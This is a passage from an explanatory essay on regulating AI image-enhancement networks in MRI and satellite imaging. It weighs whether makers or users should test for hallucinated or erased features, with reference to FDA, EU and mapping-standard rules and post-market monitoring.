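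An MRI reconstruction network is hard to place on such a scale of independence. A radiologist reads the scan and makes the diagnosis, but the network has already altered the only image of that sequence the radiologist sees. Counting the radiologist as a safeguard would therefore overstate the protection, unless the radiologist also has an unprocessed image to look at.

The FDA already has a tool, sFRC, that could produce some of the missing evidence. It suggests this patch-by-patch comparison, which is in its catalogue of regulatory science tools, to developers preparing a 510(k), but does not require it. The FDA cleared SwiftMR ten months after sFRC entered the catalogue, and the clearance summary reports noise and sharpness tests for image enhancement. Making sFRC compulsory now would be difficult, partly because nobody knows how many errors it misses.

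### The rules in Europe

The maker also has the burden of proof in the European Union. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, it must document its product's safety and performance and carry out a clinical evaluation. For most software that informs a diagnosis or treatment, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess this evidence before the product goes on sale. The maker may use data from an equivalent device, but it must show that its own product meets the regulation's requirements.

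The EU's AI Act will add duties for AI in devices that need this outside assessment, including on training data, accuracy and human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

### In mapping, the customer checks

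Planet warns in its SuperRes disclaimer that the network may add objects that don't exist or miss real ones. It makes the customer "solely responsible for reviewing, validating, and approving any SuperRes pixel", especially before acting on it. It suggests comparing each pixel by eye with the ordinary image of the same place.

An image of a town of 100 square kilometres would have 25 million pixels to compare. At one second per pixel, the comparison would take one person more than three and a half years of full-time work. In practice, a customer would check only the places that matter, which is reasonable for a question about one building but not for a map of the whole town.

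The suggested comparison also uses the wrong reference, the 3-metre image. It can reveal a false large building where that image clearly shows water, but not a false shed that is consistent with the image. To check whether the shed exists, the customer would need a sharper photograph or a visit to the site.

Voluntary mapping standards could support a better arrangement. ISO 19157, the international standard for geographic data quality, has separate terms for items that a dataset wrongly includes (commission) and items that it wrongly leaves out (omission). These correspond closely to fabricated and removed features. The standard covers how to describe quality but sets no minimum. Planet publishes no rate for either kind of error in SuperRes. OpenSR-test, from a project funded by the European Space Agency, attempts to measure both, but developers don't have to use it.

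The closest thing to an approval system may be a pilot scheme that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced in 2024 to accredit AI models that analyse images and other geographic data. The scheme is for government work, so it would not protect a city council or an aid agency that buys sharpened images.

### The case for putting the burden on the maker

A maker can run tests that a user cannot. Planet has 10,000 test images, each paired with a sharp photograph of the same place, while customers often buy SuperRes because no such photograph is available. A patient is in an even weaker position, with no access to the measurements and no way to judge the image.

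Testing by the maker also avoids repetition. If 200 hospitals each scanned 3,000 people both ways to look for an error that affects one patient in 1,000, they would need 600,000 extra scans, while a single study by the maker would need 3,000. Hospitals would still need local checks because scanners and patients differ, but these checks could be much smaller.

Another reason to test before sale is that even a low error rate can affect many people. Michael Schlosser of HCA Healthcare, a large US hospital company, told the FDA's committee that its nurses hand patients over to the next shift about 400,000 times a week, so an error rate of 1% would mean 4,000 errors a week. Similarly, if a reconstruction network processed 10 million examinations a year and changed an important finding in one of every 1,000, it would affect 10,000 patients. Public Citizen, a consumer group, has urged the FDA to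 adopt stricter requirements for generative AI.

The main argument on the other side is the burden of regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful products and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers, among others, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but delay can do real harm. In suspected stroke, an accelerated scan can save over 11 minutes. Requiring tests on every disease before sale could keep that scan out of hospitals for years.

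Makers would spend much less if they were required only to report how often their product adds or removes a feature in a fixed set of cases, plus extra cases for the uses they advertise. SubtleHD's developers already had standard scans for comparison, so some of the expensive work was done. They would still have needed readers to look for structures that appeared in only one image of each pair, and a way to allow for small movements between scans.

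### The case for putting the burden on the user

Planet cannot know what each customer will do with an image. A false shed matters little to a farmer estimating the area of a field, but it could mislead an investigator checking whether a particular building existed. The farmer would gain little from a review designed to protect the investigator, but would share its cost. Planet also sells new images of the same places almost every day, too often for anyone to approve each one in time, so any approval would have to cover the network and its uses.

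The customer may also know things that Planet does not. A city planner can recognise a false road at once, and a user with an important question can order a sharper photograph. The ordinary 3-metre image is still available, so nobody has to rely on the sharpened version. These are good reasons for customers to check important details themselves, but much weaker reasons for the seller not to measure its error rates, because customers need those rates to decide how much checking is worthwhile.

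The disclaimer also affects people who never agreed to it, such as those waiting for a relief team that has gone to a building that does not exist. Patients face a similar problem. Under SwiftMR's stated use, clinicians remain responsible for all final decisions about patients, much as Planet's terms leave the final decision to the customer. In both cases, the person responsible may have no reliable way to detect the error.

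Delfino and colleagues advise radiologists to find out when AI has reconstructed or enhanced an image and what evidence supports the product's stated use, and to consider whether the product suits the clinical question. This advice is sensible, particularly for small lesions or highly accelerated scans, but following it won't establish whether a particular lesion is real. SubtleHD helps somewhat by keeping the original image alongside the enhanced one. If a finding appears only in the enhanced version, the radiologist has a specific reason to repeat the scan, although the finding could be a real lesion that noise hid in the original.

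### What happens after a product is in use

After a sale, US device makers must monitor harmful events, report certain corrections and recall faulty products, and the FDA can order extra surveillance for some devices. But these duties depend largely on someone noticing that the product has failed, and a doctor who is convinced by a fabricated feature won't know there is anything to report.

Current monitoring programmes were not designed for this problem. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI compares the performance of AI tools at individual hospitals with national benchmarks. According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024), Assess-AI was collecting data from 15 pilot sites and concentrated on uses such as finding bleeding in the brain on CT. A radiologist can check that kind of tool's findings against the scan, but cannot do the same for a network that produced the scan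 itself.

The committee recommended automated monitoring to detect hallucinations, but no method can yet do this reliably without a reference image. Regular double scans of a small random sample would be a more reliable check. Neither the general rules for class II devices nor Planet's terms require an equivalent check, and it is unclear who would pay for it.

Products can also change after clearance. The FDA approved a plan that lets SubtleHD's maker add stronger noise reduction and sharpening without a new 510(k). Before release, the maker must repeat its performance tests on the same data, with stricter thresholds for the new settings. If the stricter thresholds require the software to remove more noise, a setting could pass while erasing more faint lesions.

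Satellite customers have even fewer protections. Planet's disclaimer does not set up a way to tell other customers when one of them finds a false building, and mapping has no general equivalent of the duty to report harm from a medical device. Each customer may therefore have to find the same error separately, and those who never check will keep using the image.
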